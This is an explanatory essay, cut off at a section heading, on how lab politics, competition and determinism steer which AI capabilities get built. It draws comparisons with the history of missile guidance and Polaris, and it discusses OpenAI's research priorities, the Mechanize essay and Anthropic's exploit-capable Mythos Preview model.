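# How organisational politics inside research labs steers which AI capabilities get built

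## Where a lab's direction is decided

Frontier labs train the most capable AI models of their time. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Their main product is the general-purpose model, a single piece of software that can summarise a report, write a computer program or plan a trip. In this field, a capability is any one thing a model can do.

A new model usually improves at many things at once, partly because models are getting bigger. But the people who run the labs also push some capabilities, such as writing software, much harder than others. They decide the order of the work and the form in which outsiders can use the result. These choices together make up the direction of AI development. Direction is separate from speed. Two labs could improve equally fast while one put its effort into software agents and the other into predicting the shapes of proteins.

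People disagree about what sets a lab's direction. Technological determinists hold that the technology follows its own path, so it makes little difference who runs the labs or how. Others emphasise rivalry between companies, or the influence of whoever funds the work. Another possible influence is everyday politics inside the labs, where teams compete for computers and executives' time, though this is harder to see from outside. Historians and sociologists have traced such politics in detail in the laboratories and military offices behind American nuclear weapons. The record for AI labs is much thinner, and a good deal of it comes from executives talking about their own companies.

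### How a model is made

A model is a very large network of simple calculating units. Training adjusts the strength of the connections between them until the output improves. People who want a particular capability can't write it in by hand, so they have to get it indirectly, through the training material, the behaviour they reward and the computing power (compute) they use. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 independent experts, splits the process into six stages that overlap in practice. Each stage involves a choice that affects what the model will be good at, and the same people do not make all of these choices.

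Decisions about a model's capabilities start with its training data. Developers collect text, images and audio from across the internet, remove duplicates and harmful material, and adjust the balance of topics and languages. Adding a lot of computer code should make the model better at programming, while removing documents with dangerous knowledge should reduce what it knows about, say, pathogens. These choices are small and numerous, so the researchers who handle the data probably make most of them without asking anyone senior. Outsiders can only guess, because few labs disclose much about their training data.

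Pre-training comes next. The model trains on billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months, using tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and becomes a "base model" with broad knowledge and no particular job. Building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. The people at the top of the company decide how much compute to use and on which design. Since chips that are busy with one run are unavailable for anything else, they are also deciding what to leave undone.

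In a podcast interview, *How OpenAI Shapes Its Research And What's Next* (2025), OpenAI's research chief, Mark Chen, said that every month or two he and Jakub Pachocki, who runs the research with him, rank about 300 projects in a spreadsheet. They communicate their priorities to the research staff, then about 500 people, partly through how they allocate compute. In a second interview, *OpenAI’s Research Playbook* (2026), Chen said the main research areas were pre-training, reinforcement learning, and alignment with post-training. Three to five bets from each go into the main plan and get large blocks of compute, while managers have a looser pool to hand out as they see fit. Chen has reason to make the process sound orderly, and a researcher whose project ranked low might describe it differently.

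The base model next goes through post-training, which pushes it towards chosen behaviour and skills. Engineers may train it further on examples from one field, such as a large set of medical scans. They may also use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task and training strengthens whatever earned a good mark. The marks can come from people who say which answers they prefer, or from an automatic check, such as whether a program gives the right output. Post-training teams and their managers typically choose the tasks and decide what earns a reward, while product staff pass on what customers want.

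According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, improvements since early 2025 have come increasingly from post-training and from extra compute at the moment of use, whereas earlier ones came mostly from making models larger. If that is right, more of the progress now depends on steps where somebody has to choose particular skills, so there is more to steer than there was a few years ago. The choice is still constrained, though. Chen pointed out that reinforcement learning works best where an answer is plainly right or wrong, as in mathematics and code, and worst in areas like creative writing, where two experts can disagree completely about the same piece.

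Developers alternate between post-training and testing until the results satisfy them. Many of the tests are benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks used to score a model and compare it with others. The choice of which scores count affects a lab's direction, because a team that knows its score will work to raise it. Chen said in *OpenAI's Research Playbook* that he and Pachocki put a lot of their effort into steering the tests, looking for gaps or for abilities they want. He remarked that every capability is "on the flip side" a test. He also favours keeping the people who write the tests apart from the people who improve the models, so that the test writers have no motive to make the tests easy.

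The last decision is whether and how to release the model. Developers first build it into a product. ChatGPT, for example, is a system that combines several models, such as GPT-5, with a chat window, web access and filters. The company may then offer the product to the public, sell access to other firms, publish the model's weights (its connection strengths) for anyone to download, or keep the model for its own staff. The chief executive and a few colleagues usually have the final say, after product, safety and legal staff have argued for their views. They may also attach conditions to a release. In 2025, for example, several developers could not rule out that their new models might help a novice make biological or chemical weapons, and they released them with extra safeguards. After release, user feedback goes into the next round of updates, so a model's users have some influence on its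 successor. The public knows least about models that a company uses only internally.

### What organisational politics means

Organisational politics is bargaining among people and units that have different goals but need the same resources or approvals. It can happen without anyone acting in bad faith.

In *How OpenAI Shapes Its Research And What's Next*, Chen's interviewer gives an everyday example from his time at the *New York Times*, which held a meeting to choose the stories for page one. Everybody in the room had spent weeks or months on the story they were pitching and believed it was the most important of the day, but page one has room for only a few. The choice depended on what had happened in the world, and surely also on who argued well and whose judgement the senior editors trusted. Even if everyone was sincere, the front page would come out differently with different people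 in the room.

Compute is the main scarce resource in an AI lab, like front-page space at a newspaper. Chen agreed with the comparison. He said his hardest calls are telling a team that there is no funding for its project at the moment, and that staff are inventive about "backroom deals" to get the chips they need. Missing out has longer effects in a lab than at a newspaper. A story that misses page one can still run inside, but a research idea without compute produces no results, so its supporters have nothing new to show at the next meeting.

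### Three explanations from the study of nuclear weapons

Scholars of the Cold War arms race asked what determined which missiles and warheads got built, much as people now ask about AI capabilities. *Theoretical models of weapons development* (Spinardi, 1994), a chapter of a book on the US Navy's submarine-launched missiles, placed their answers between two extremes.

At one extreme, the "politics in command" view holds that leaders assess the threats their country faces, decide what they need, and order weapons to match. Spinardi noted that this view resembles the "realist" school of international relations, which sees competition between states with no authority above them as the main cause. In an AI lab, it means that a chief executive and a research chief set a goal, perhaps because a rival is ahead or because customers will pay, and then assign compute, data and staff to it. Chen's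 spreadsheet fits this view well. Anyone who wanted to change the lab's direction would need to persuade a few people at the top.

At the other extreme is "technology out of control", the idea that weapons improve because improvement is possible, and the strategic reasons come afterwards. It has two strands. In the first, the push comes from the technology itself, as one advance makes the next one obvious and engineers take it. In the second, the push comes from the developers, whose careers and budgets depend on there always being a next model. An AI version of the first strand starts from scaling laws, the finding that models improve in a regular way as developers add compute. Chen said in *OpenAI's Research Playbook* that these have held over almost ten orders of magnitude and that he sees no reason for them to stop. On that view, a lab's leaders mainly decide how fast to move along an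 existing curve. An AI version of the second strand would involve researchers who continue a line of work because they are good at it.

The third explanation is bureaucratic politics, which Spinardi groups with theories that trace weapons to the internal social structure of the state. A government contains many organisations, each with its own mission and pride, and what it builds or does comes out of their bargaining and may be something none of them set out to get. *Inventing Accuracy*, the sociologist Donald MacKenzie's history of missile guidance, gives an example (quoted in Beauman 2020). Had nuclear war broken out early in 1961, at least 170 American nuclear weapons would have been aimed at Moscow, though a tiny fraction of them would have destroyed the city. According to MacKenzie, the main reason was that no branch of the armed services wanted to give up the Soviet capital for a less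 prestigious target, but he warned that the story is poorly documented and may not be quite accurate. In an AI lab, evidence for this explanation would be a model whose strengths reflect which team won compute, or a product that is a compromise between research, sales and safety staff.

The second strand of "out of control" is close to bargaining, since people pursue their interests in both. They differ in whether anyone could stop those people, because bargaining implies other parties who might have won.

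It is hard to choose among the three because the same events often fit them all. Reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem in explicit steps before they answer and use more compute to do so, are one example. OpenAI was early with a model called o1. Chen says the project was an unpopular bet inside the company because pre-training followed by post-training was working well, and colleagues asked why they should do anything else. He credits Pachocki, OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever and others with the conviction to start, and says it then took a lot of steering to bring the whole company round.

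Politics in command? Certainly: leaders saw something and directed resources to it. But it is equally a story of bureaucratic politics, in which a minority with high standing overcame people who had a successful programme to protect, and might have lost if their standing had been lower. And a determinist can point out that by 2025 both Google and OpenAI had reasoning systems that solved problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad at gold-medal level, and that the Chinese company DeepSeek had a strong one too. If OpenAI had said no, somebody else would have said yes. (Chen, for his part, was on the winning side and told the story after it had won. Bets that failed for want of a patron leave fewer interviews behind.)

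### Whether, when, by whom and in what form

Much of the disagreement comes from treating four questions as one: whether a capability ever gets built, when it appears, who builds it and what form it takes. The determinist's remark about reasoning models addresses the first question, and the account of internal resistance at OpenAI is mostly about when and by whom, so both can be true.

Technological determinism is most plausible on the question of whether a capability gets built at all, but evidence on that question is also the hardest to get, because there is only one history to examine. The fact that several labs arrived at the same capability is some evidence for determinism. It would be stronger evidence if they had arrived independently, but the later labs knew from o1 that the capability was possible, and knowing that removes much of the difficulty in research.

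A lab's internal politics plausibly matters a good deal to when a capability gets built. Chen said in late 2025 that OpenAI had bet on reasoning more than two years earlier. If the doubters had won, the first reasoning model would probably have come later, though nobody can say whether by three months or three years.

Who builds a capability first is a separate question from who eventually has it. Few developers can afford to build a leading model, but the number with its capabilities can grow quickly, partly through distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites researchers who gave a model advanced skills in this way with as few as 1,000 examples. Distillation needs a stronger model to copy from, so it spreads existing capabilities but doesn't advance the frontier. Being first still has advantages. Chen argues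 for bold bets on the grounds that whoever finds the next approach gets to shape how it develops.

People seem to have the most room to decide what form a capability takes. An AI system that finds security flaws in software may well be coming whatever any single lab does. In one competition, an AI agent had already found 77% of the flaws in real software. But it still makes a large difference whether the developer sells the system to anyone, gives it first to the people who maintain the software, or puts the weights online, and scaling laws don't determine that choice.

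*Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026), a critique of determinist thinking about AI's future, cites the historian Alex Roland's view that technology opens a door and people decide whether to walk through it. Jedlička uses this view against two forms of determinism. In the strong form, technology follows an internal logic and dictates what happens to society. In the weaker form, technology and society influence each other, but technical momentum has the larger influence. People are involved both in inventing a technology and in adopting it, and those who want to adopt it may pay others to invent it.

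Decisions about how to release a model and who can use it also affect one another. When a lab publishes a new model's weights, anyone with the hardware can run it, and the lab cannot reverse this later because it cannot recall copies that people have already made.

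## The case that technology sets its own direction

Few scholars call themselves technological determinists. In *On Technological Determinism* (2015), the political scientist Allan Dafoe reviewed 60 works from three leading journals on the study of technology and noted that critics mostly use the term to dismiss other people's arguments. Dafoe, who later joined Google DeepMind, thought the idea deserved more serious consideration and proposed a version that doesn't treat machines as having a will of their own.

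In Dafoe's version of the argument, countries and companies choose their technology freely, but those that choose technology that brings them more money or military strength grow, and in time they buy, outbid or conquer the rest. Eventually nearly all the survivors use that technology, and a historian who sees only the result may conclude that it followed a path of its own. Dafoe also held that determinists and their opponents can both be right because they look at different scales. People's decisions explain most of what happens in one organisation over a few years, while competition explains more across a whole economy over a century.

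### How competition picks a direction

The argument needs few assumptions, as an invented example shows. Two AI labs, Alder and Birch, each start with 50 units of resources (money, chips and staff combined). Alder builds agents that do whole jobs, which doubles its resources every year. Birch builds assistants that help people do their own jobs, and its resources grow by 50% a year. Each lab reinvests everything it earns in its own line of work.

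| Year | Alder (agents) | Birch (assistants) | Share going to agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 50 | 50% |
| 1 | 100 | 75 | 57% |
| 2 | 200 | 113 | 64% |
| 3 | 400 | 169 | 70% |
| 4 | 800 | 253 | 76% |

Nobody at either lab has changed their mind, and Birch has even grown to five times its original size. Yet 76% of the resources in this example now go into agents, and a newcomer looking for a job would reasonably say that the field had moved toward agents.

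The result depends on how much time passes. After one year Alder's lead is small, but after ten years agents would have about 95% of the resources. So the argument is a poor guide to anything settled within a year or two, such as whether a tool for attacking software comes out before the tool for defending it.

The returns also have to go back into the work. If Alder's owners took out half of each year's gain, Alder would grow by a factor of 1.5 too, and the two labs would stay level.

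The slower lab may also have nobody to protect it. A wealthy patron who wanted Birch to keep pace with Alder would have to add 25 units in the first year, then 50, 100 and 200, a total of 375 over four years. Governments, foundations and parent companies with another profitable business do pay for things like this. But the amount needed doubles every year, so a patron who wants to keep an alternative alive does best to start early and should expect to be asked for more.

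I think the example's weakest assumption is that growth rates are fixed in advance. In practice, people help to set them. If a court made Alder pay for its agents' mistakes, agents might grow more slowly than assistants, and the same arithmetic would then favour Birch. Competition rewards whatever is profitable under the current rules, which people can contest, and it can only select among things that somebody has tried.

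### The Mechanize essay

Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) make a much bolder claim in *The future of AI is already written*, which they wrote for Mechanize, a San Francisco start-up that wants to automate all work. They hold that societies will develop roughly the same technologies in roughly the same order whatever anyone decides, and that these technologies include AI agents able to replace workers entirely. They compare humanity to a stream running down into a valley, where barriers can only delay the water's arrival at the bottom. On this view, choosing to build assistants instead of agents would at most delay the agents.

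Barnett and colleagues' main evidence is simultaneous invention. In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently found the same way to extract aluminium with an electric current. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly identical telephones on the same day in 1876. Barnett and colleagues add that societies with no contact developed similar technologies and institutions. Before they met, the Aztecs and the Spanish both had irrigated fields, street grids, currency, tax officials and standing armies. For AI, they estimate from Nvidia's chip revenue that enough computing power to train a model like GPT-4 first existed around 2020. OpenAI trained GPT-4 two years later.

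Some people who argue that technology sets its own direction also answer the objection that people have held some technologies back. They say nuclear power was easy to restrict because coal, oil and gas did the same job, while nuclear weapons had no substitute and countries went on building them despite treaties. They treat human cloning as a real but weak exception, because it would take decades to give anyone an advantage. They class full automation with nuclear weapons, because it would pay off quickly and has no substitute.

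Luke Drago, co-founder of the start-up Workshop Labs, answered them point by point in *Technocalvinism*. He starts with the Aztecs, who put wheels on toys but never used them for transport. Some historians explain this by the lack of suitable draught animals. Drago replies that a handcart doesn't need one, and that the Incas had llamas but loaded goods onto the animals' backs. Whichever explanation is right, a useful and well-understood device went unused for transport for centuries, which is hard to reconcile with a fixed order of invention.

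Renewable energy is a better example for AI, because people deliberately changed the order in which technologies developed. Solar and wind power couldn't compete with fossil fuels at first, but governments and investors funded them until they could. According to Drago, the same thing happened in AI, where donors who expected no return funded OpenAI at the start. They played the role of the patron in the invented example, and in this case they backed what became the winning side.

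Drago's most damaging objection is that nothing could count against the essay. If a technology arrives, it was inevitable, and if it doesn't, its advantage must have been too small. Barnett and colleagues could answer this by saying beforehand how large an advantage has to be and how long a delay would prove them wrong, but they don't. They do concede that people may be able to delay or regulate a technology. This is a considerable concession, because delaying one technology by ten years but not another can change the order in which they arrive.

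Simultaneous invention is good evidence that no single inventor was essential, which is a narrower claim than that technology sets its own direction. Hall and Héroult could read the same chemistry, so it isn't surprising that both saw the next step. We can learn little from their case about possible inventions that nobody made, because those leave no patents to compare.

The authors also had a financial interest in the subject. Mechanize makes simulated workplaces, tests and grading systems that AI companies can use to train agents, as SiliconANGLE reported in *Google targets AI startup Mechanize's technology and talent in proposed $1.5B deal* (2026). It had raised $9.1 million from investors earlier that year. The essay ends with a job advertisement: "Want to help accelerate the inevitable? We're hiring software engineers."

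In August 2026 Business Insider, citing four people familiar with the talks, reported that Google was discussing a deal worth more than $1.5 billion to license Mechanize's technology and hire some of its staff. Both companies declined to comment, according to Phoenix's *谷歌可能以超15亿美元价格收购AI编码代理公司Mechanize* (2026), a Chinese account of that report. The deal was complete by 12 September. Sina's *谷歌完成对创企Mechanize的人才收购，旨在补齐自家AI编程短板* (2026), also citing Business Insider, reported that Besiroglu had been at Google DeepMind since August and that more than ten Mechanize engineers had moved there too.

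Drago thinks the recruiting undermines the claim that the technology is inevitable, since nobody needs to hire people to make an inevitable thing happen. This goes too far, because someone can believe that a thing will certainly happen and still want it sooner, or want to be the one who gets paid for it. But Google's interest does count against the claim. Its coding agents had a reputation for lagging behind those of Anthropic and OpenAI, and it responded by pursuing a small group of people with a particular skill. If the technology were bound to arrive at the same time by any route, those people would not be worth so much.

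### Abilities nobody ordered

A capability can also emerge as a by-product that nobody chose. In April 2026, Anthropic said this had happened with its model Claude Mythos Preview, which was far better than its predecessors at writing exploits, programs that use a software flaw to take control of the software. In one test on the Firefox browser, Anthropic's earlier Claude Opus 4.6 had produced two working exploits in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview produced 181, according to the news site Claw Times.

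Later tests also showed a large jump. In *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) reported results on 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs web programs. Mythos Preview exploited 21 of them to run code of its own choosing, the most serious kind of break-in. Only one other model on the scoreboard managed this, on two flaws and with the help of special software. On a broader set of 898 flaws, Mythos Preview succeeded by the intended route on 157 and Opus 4.6 on 15.

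In a post of 7 April 2026 titled "Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities", Anthropic wrote, as quoted by Claw Times, "We did not explicitly train Mythos Preview to have these capabilities." The company attributed them to general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy.

Readers interpreted that post quite differently. A course page at Old Dominion University (2026) described the models as "honed to excel" at security tasks, while *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, said that Anthropic had not trained the model on security-related tasks at all. Anthropic ruled out only a training effort aimed at writing exploits. It did not say how much of the training text was about security flaws, or whether some of the coding exercises involved finding and repairing them.

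Outsiders can't check whether the ability was accidental, because they can't see the training data. Anthropic also has reasons to favour that account, since it makes the company look less reckless and its general methods look more powerful. Independent testers have confirmed the jump in ability but can't tell what caused it. Epoch AI, the research group that Besiroglu co-founded before Mechanize, gathered about fifteen security benchmarks and found a major advance in writing exploits. The UK's AI Security Institute also found an improvement, though models in this field were already improving fast. Two years earlier, the best ones could barely finish beginners' tasks.

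That trend supports the determinists' case, and so does the nature of the work. Writing good software and breaking it require many of the same skills: reading unfamiliar code, noticing an assumption that can fail, and trying one thing after another for hours. If Anthropic's account is right, a lab that pushes hard on writing software will also get much of the ability to break it, whether it wants that or not. Because capabilities develop together, anyone's ability to choose among them is limited.

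Still, Anthropic deliberately pushed the model towards coding and autonomy. Its coding product, Claude Code, had already won many business customers. Anthropic also chose to restrict the model's release, and Cheng and colleagues say that its hacking ability was one of the main reasons. Through Project Glasswing, the company gave the model to large technology companies and more than 40 other organisations so that they could repair their own software first. Cheng and colleagues expected models of similar strength to be widely available within six to twelve months, so the restricted release gave defenders some time, but probably not much.

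### Forecasts that bring themselves about

Barnett and colleagues quote the sociologist Robert Merton, who thought that simultaneous discovery was the normal pattern in science. Merton also gave social science the concept of the self-fulfilling prophecy, a forecast that comes true because people act on it. In the usual example, which Jedlička repeats, customers hear that a bank is about to fail and rush to withdraw their money, which makes it fail even if its finances had been sound.

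Economists had written about "natural trajectories", lines of improvement that engineers follow as if there were no alternative. Donald MacKenzie replied that a trajectory lasts partly because people believe it will. They put their money and careers into the approach they expect to win, the neglected approaches don't improve, and a few years later the forecast seems to have been right.

His case was the laser gyroscope. A gyroscope measures how an aircraft is turning for the pilot or autopilot, and for decades the instrument relied on a spinning wheel. The laser version sends two beams of light in opposite directions around a closed loop. When the aircraft turns, one beam has slightly further to travel than the other, and the difference gives the rate of turn. Engineers at the American company Sperry demonstrated one in 1963, but during slow turns the two beams tended to lock together, and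 the instrument registered no movement.

Honeywell, another American firm, spent years on the problem, partly with military money, and got round it by making the device vibrate slightly. In the late 1970s Boeing chose Honeywell's laser system for its new 757 and 767 airliners. In MacKenzie's account, other makers, including some that had doubts about lasers, then adopted them because they expected customers to ask for them. Investment in mechanical gyroscopes dried up, and they came to look obsolete. Yet the designers of long-range missiles, who had different needs, kept using them.

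Belief decided which problem got years of effort, but it could not guarantee a solution. Honeywell still had to solve a real problem in physics, and if the vibration trick had failed, confidence alone would not have put lasers into airliners.

A research idea can win over a better one because it happens to suit the available computers and software. Sara Hooker, a computer scientist then at Google, called this "the hardware lottery" in a 2020 essay. *A narrowing of AI research* (Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos, 2022) illustrates it with deep learning, the method behind today's AI models. Researchers had many of its key ideas between the 1950s and the 1980s but could not use them on a large scale until the 2010s. By then the video-game industry had paid for the development of graphics chips, which turned out to suit the calculations very well. Once deep learning was ahead, it attracted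 money, which paid for more data and more chips designed around it.

A determinist could cite the timing as support, since deep learning took off soon after the hardware was ready. But the hardware was ready because of demand for video games. If the chip industry had grown up around other customers, a different approach to AI might have had the early lead. Economists call this path dependence, meaning that early events make later changes of direction harder. Klinger and colleagues give the example of nuclear power, where early military demand led the industry to adopt reactors cooled by ordinary water, a design less suitable for civilian use.

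They also tried to measure whether AI research was becoming less varied. They ran a topic model, a program that finds groups of words that tend to occur together and treats each as a topic, on the AI papers from a large public site for research manuscripts. This let them calculate how the spread of papers across topics changed over time. They then compared papers involving companies with the rest, and used citations and joint work to gauge the companies' influence.

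The variety of AI research topics had stopped growing in the years before the study. Research involving companies tended to be less varied and more influential than academic research. Company researchers concentrated on deep learning methods that need large amounts of data and computing power. They did less work on other methods, ethical and social questions, and uses in fields such as health.

The paper's result is closer to a standstill than to the narrowing in its title. The comparison also can't show that companies caused it, because a company may hire people who already worked on deep learning. The paper dates from January 2022, ten months before ChatGPT, so it describes the field before most of the investment arrived. The result is consistent with a self-reinforcing lead for deep learning, but it is equally consistent with researchers choosing deep learning because it was the best method.

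### Ever larger language models

The bet on ever-larger language models resembles a self-fulfilling prophecy in some ways. In a talk he published in his newsletter, Import AI (2026), Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark argued that the scaling laws, combined with the hundreds of billions of dollars companies are now spending on computing facilities, mean that "some amount of future progress is already locked in." His forecast depends on this spending, and companies are spending because they believe such forecasts.

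The money also changes how Dafoe's mechanism works. In the invented example, competition rewarded results, because Alder grew when its agents earned more. But much of the money for AI computing comes before the earnings meant to justify it, so investors are rewarding a prediction. A direction that few of them believe in may never get far enough to produce results. Rival labs that watch each other's spending strengthen this effect.

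The comparison with the bank is limited, because a run can ruin a sound bank but money can't make a bad method good. Expert systems, which tried to capture specialists' knowledge as written rules, attracted plenty of confidence and funding in the 1980s and still disappointed their backers. Larger models could have disappointed at any step, but the scaling laws have held so far. This is strong evidence of something real about how these systems learn, which forecasts alone could not have produced.

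Nobody knows whether another approach would have done as well with the same support, because nobody has spent a comparable sum on one. A researcher with an alternative therefore has to argue from small experiments against a method that has had enormous ones, and the gap widens with each new data centre. Funders could fairly test whether the current direction is the only one by backing an alternative for several years, though this would cost far more now than in 2015. The scale would have to be large enough that a failure would reflect the approach itself.

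## How missile accuracy became a goal

The laser gyroscope was one part of the larger study in Donald MacKenzie's *Inventing Accuracy*. American missiles became steadily more accurate from 1945 onwards, which looks like the arms race's best evidence for technological determinism. MacKenzie interviewed the engineers who built the guidance systems and the officials who chose among them to find out who had wanted greater accuracy and why. *Inventing Accuracy* won the Society for Social Studies of Science's Fleck Prize, and *Donald MacKenzie's Inventing Accuracy and the Science Wars* (Chaudhury, 2019) suggested that the book's ideas may also apply to AI.

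### Steering without signals from outside

A long-range ballistic missile's engines burn for only a few minutes. The warhead then coasts through space and falls, so where it lands depends mostly on its position, speed and direction when the engines stop. Some early missiles took corrections by radio from the ground, but an enemy could jam the signal or bomb the station. Inertial guidance needs no signal, because instruments on board measure the missile's movement.

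Passengers in a windowless lift can feel it speed up and slow down, and with good enough senses they could work out which floor they had reached. In a missile, three accelerometers measure changes of speed along three directions at right angles to each other. A computer adds up these changes over time to get the speed, then adds up the speed over time to get the distance. A rocket that gains 30 metres per second every second for 200 seconds reaches 6,000 metres per second, 600 km from where it started.

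The calculation works only if the accelerometers keep pointing the same way while the missile turns around them, so they sit on a platform that gyroscopes hold steady. A gyroscope's fast-spinning wheel resists any change in the direction of its axis, which makes it a good reference for detecting and correcting tilt in the platform. But friction and tiny imbalances make the wheel drift. If the drift tilted the platform by a tenth of a degree, a missile travelling at 7,000 metres per second would have a sideways speed of about 12 metres per second that the computer had not registered, and after 8,000 km it would land roughly ten kilometres off. Reducing that miss to 100 metres would require a tilt a hundred times smaller.

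### Draper's laboratory

Charles Stark Draper ran the Instrumentation Laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). When he took up inertial navigation in the 1940s, it required gyroscopes a hundred to a thousand times better than those available. Some people doubted the whole idea. The physicist George Gamow pointed out that an accelerometer can't distinguish the pull of gravity from a change of speed, so a navigator who lost track of which way was down would misread the aircraft's movement.

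Draper needed money before he had the instruments to justify it, and he had the contacts to get it. His laboratory had designed a successful wartime gunsight for the Navy, and military officers came to MIT to take his courses. One of them, Leighton Davis, later headed the Air Force laboratory that paid for early work on inertial navigation.

In February 1953 Draper's team flew a bomber from Massachusetts to Los Angeles with an inertial system steering it. The flight made it hard to keep calling the method impossible, although the apparatus was bulky and finding a city is far easier than hitting a missile silo. The team also showed its sponsors graphs of how accuracy was improving, so even an officer who knew nothing about bearings or lubricants could see the trend.

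MacKenzie thought this persuasion mattered at least as much as the equations. In a 1994 review for the American Physical Society (APS), the physicist Dietrich Schroeer quotes the book's phrase for it, "changing people's perceptions and gathering resources." The result was a self-fulfilling prophecy like the one MacKenzie described for laser gyroscopes. Sponsors who expected better accuracy paid for it, and each improvement made the next graph easier to believe.

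Over the following decades gyroscopes improved about a hundred-thousandfold. Warheads from the Air Force's MX missile, which used a guidance system from Draper's laboratory, landed on average less than 100 metres from their targets after flying 8,000 km. That is like an archer missing the centre of a target 100 metres away by little more than a millimetre.

Skilled engineers working on gyroscopes don't always keep improving accuracy. MacKenzie found at least eight other sites in the United States that developed similar instruments. Engineers at most of them reached the accuracy the customer had set, then worked on making the instruments more reliable, lighter or cheaper. This makes sense for a customer such as an airline, because once a navigation system is accurate enough to find the airport, more accuracy doesn't make it more useful.

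The study's strongest evidence is its comparison of Draper's laboratory with the other sites. Engineers at those sites worked in the same decades, with the same physics and much the same training and materials, but they had different goals and so improved different things. The comparison can't show whether somebody else would have pursued extreme accuracy if Draper hadn't, because the other sites knew that his laboratory was already doing it.

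The laboratory's finances help to explain why it specialised in accuracy. A company could spend heavily on making a gyroscope cheaper and recover the money by selling thousands. A university laboratory had no capital for factories and generally left production to industrial firms, so it had little to gain from making instruments cheaper and little chance of competing on price. It could instead sell the design of the most accurate instrument anyone knew how to make, and the armed services would pay for that before production began.

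Other organisations in the arms race found niches in this way. The US Army, for example, specialised in battlefield nuclear weapons after losing the competition for long-range ones to the Air Force, according to Sébastien Miraglia's *Nuclear strategy and the development of military technology*, a study for the Norwegian Institute for Defence Studies.

### What the customers wanted to hit

The value of accuracy depends on the target. The distance at which an explosion produces a given blast pressure grows only with the cube root of its power, so halving the miss distance helps against a buried concrete silo about as much as making the bomb eight times more powerful. It helps very little against a city, because a large nuclear weapon that lands half a mile off will still destroy most of the same buildings.

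Air Force officers wanted to destroy the other side's weapons, a policy known as counterforce, so they were natural customers for Draper. As Schroeer notes, their support was so dependable that the MX's guidance system existed before anyone decided to develop the missile.

The Navy started from a similar position and abandoned it. In the late 1940s its leaders objected to bombing cities on moral and military grounds, and wanted to use nuclear weapons on targets such as submarine pens and airfields. According to Miraglia, three things then changed. In 1953 President Eisenhower's government adopted "massive retaliation", a policy of answering even a limited Soviet attack with an overwhelming nuclear one. In February 1955 a panel of scientists recommended ballistic missiles, which the Navy's own engineering bureaus thought too dangerous to use at sea. And in November 1955 the head of the Navy,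 Admiral Arleigh Burke, bypassed those bureaus by creating a Special Projects Office, led by Rear Admiral William Raborn, who reported only to Burke.

Miraglia calls this a critical juncture, a short period when an organisation is new or shaken and several directions are open to it. The new office had no routines, no missile of its own and enemies inside the Navy, so its leaders adapted their plans to suit whoever could help the office survive. They first told naval aviators that the missile would knock out Soviet air defences and clear the way for carrier aircraft. On 11 January 1957 Raborn told the National Security Council much the same about the planned missile, Polaris. The council's members wanted a weapon that threatened cities, and the programme got a lower priority than the other missile projects.

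Within days, civilian analysts working for the Navy proposed almost the reverse, and Burke ordered Raborn to follow their plan. Raborn, a religious man and a former aviator, disliked the idea of burning cities. That June he was still describing Polaris as support for carrier strikes.

Miraglia describes the two plans as organisational frames, a concept from the political scientist Lynn Eden. A frame is an organisation's settled way of defining its problems and the solutions it will consider. Outsiders can identify a frame by asking about four things, and the table compares the plans on each.

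| | Raborn's presentation, 11 January 1957 | The plan Burke imposed |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | A small missile able to destroy hardened military targets | Deterring war by threatening cities |
| Problems | Precision, rapid fire, finding out what had been hit | Keeping the launcher safe, destroying cities and industry |
| Solutions | Precise navigation, fast launch drills, better communications | Basing at sea, long range, a powerful warhead |
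| Limits | Missile under 30,000 pounds | Ready for launch from ships before 1961 |

The Navy office that developed Polaris did not treat accuracy as a problem to solve. It designed the first version to land within about four miles of its target and left out a star-tracker, a device that sights stars in flight to correct the missile's course. Polaris was much less accurate than it might have been, but it was excellent for threatening Moscow from under the sea, and the first submarine went on patrol with it in 1960.

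### How the choice hardened

Burke could reverse the missile's purpose with a memorandum because the office had built almost nothing yet. Later officials found the same organisation much harder to redirect. Miraglia attributes this to path dependence caused by sunk costs, organisational knowledge and increasing returns.

Sunk costs are the money, skills and equipment that an organisation has put into one approach and would lose by changing. The office chose solid fuel because filling a rocket with very cold liquid fuel on a ship was slow and dangerous. A few years later, engineers elsewhere had liquid fuels that could be stored in the missile and gave more thrust for their weight. The office stayed with solid fuel, even for a small steering engine on its Poseidon missile that had to stop and start in flight, which solid fuel does badly. To keep the missile's range, its designers had to reduce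 its payload. The office may still have been right to avoid liquid fuel, since the Soviet submarine K-219 sank in 1986 after an explosion in a tube holding a liquid-fuelled missile.

What an organisation's staff know also limits the options they consider. After 1957 the Navy's office kept a small research project on hitting military targets, in case national policy changed. It included a star-tracker, a single large warhead and a device to report back on each shot. In the early 1960s Robert McNamara, President Kennedy's defence secretary, rewarded the office for building missiles that could survive an attack and threaten cities afterwards, and the staff let the project lapse. By 1964 nearly all the leaders from 1957 had gone. New arrivals sometimes asked why the missiles were aimed at cities, but nobody answered. In interviews years later, most former leaders believed that the programme had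 always been about surviving an attack and striking back at cities.

Forgetting may not be the whole explanation. Levering Smith, the technical director, was one of the few who stayed throughout, and he was known for opposing counterforce. An organisation may forget an option more quickly when a senior person opposes it.

Increasing returns mean that an approach improves with use and so looks better and better beside untried alternatives. The US Navy office that developed Polaris had put several warheads on one version of it as a cheap way to get more out of a small missile. When the Soviet Union began building defences against missiles, the US Air Force and Britain's Royal Navy worked on decoys to confuse them. The US Navy office added more warheads, which it already knew how to do. That was a sensible choice given its experience, and it left the office even more experienced in the same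 method.

### Poseidon and Trident

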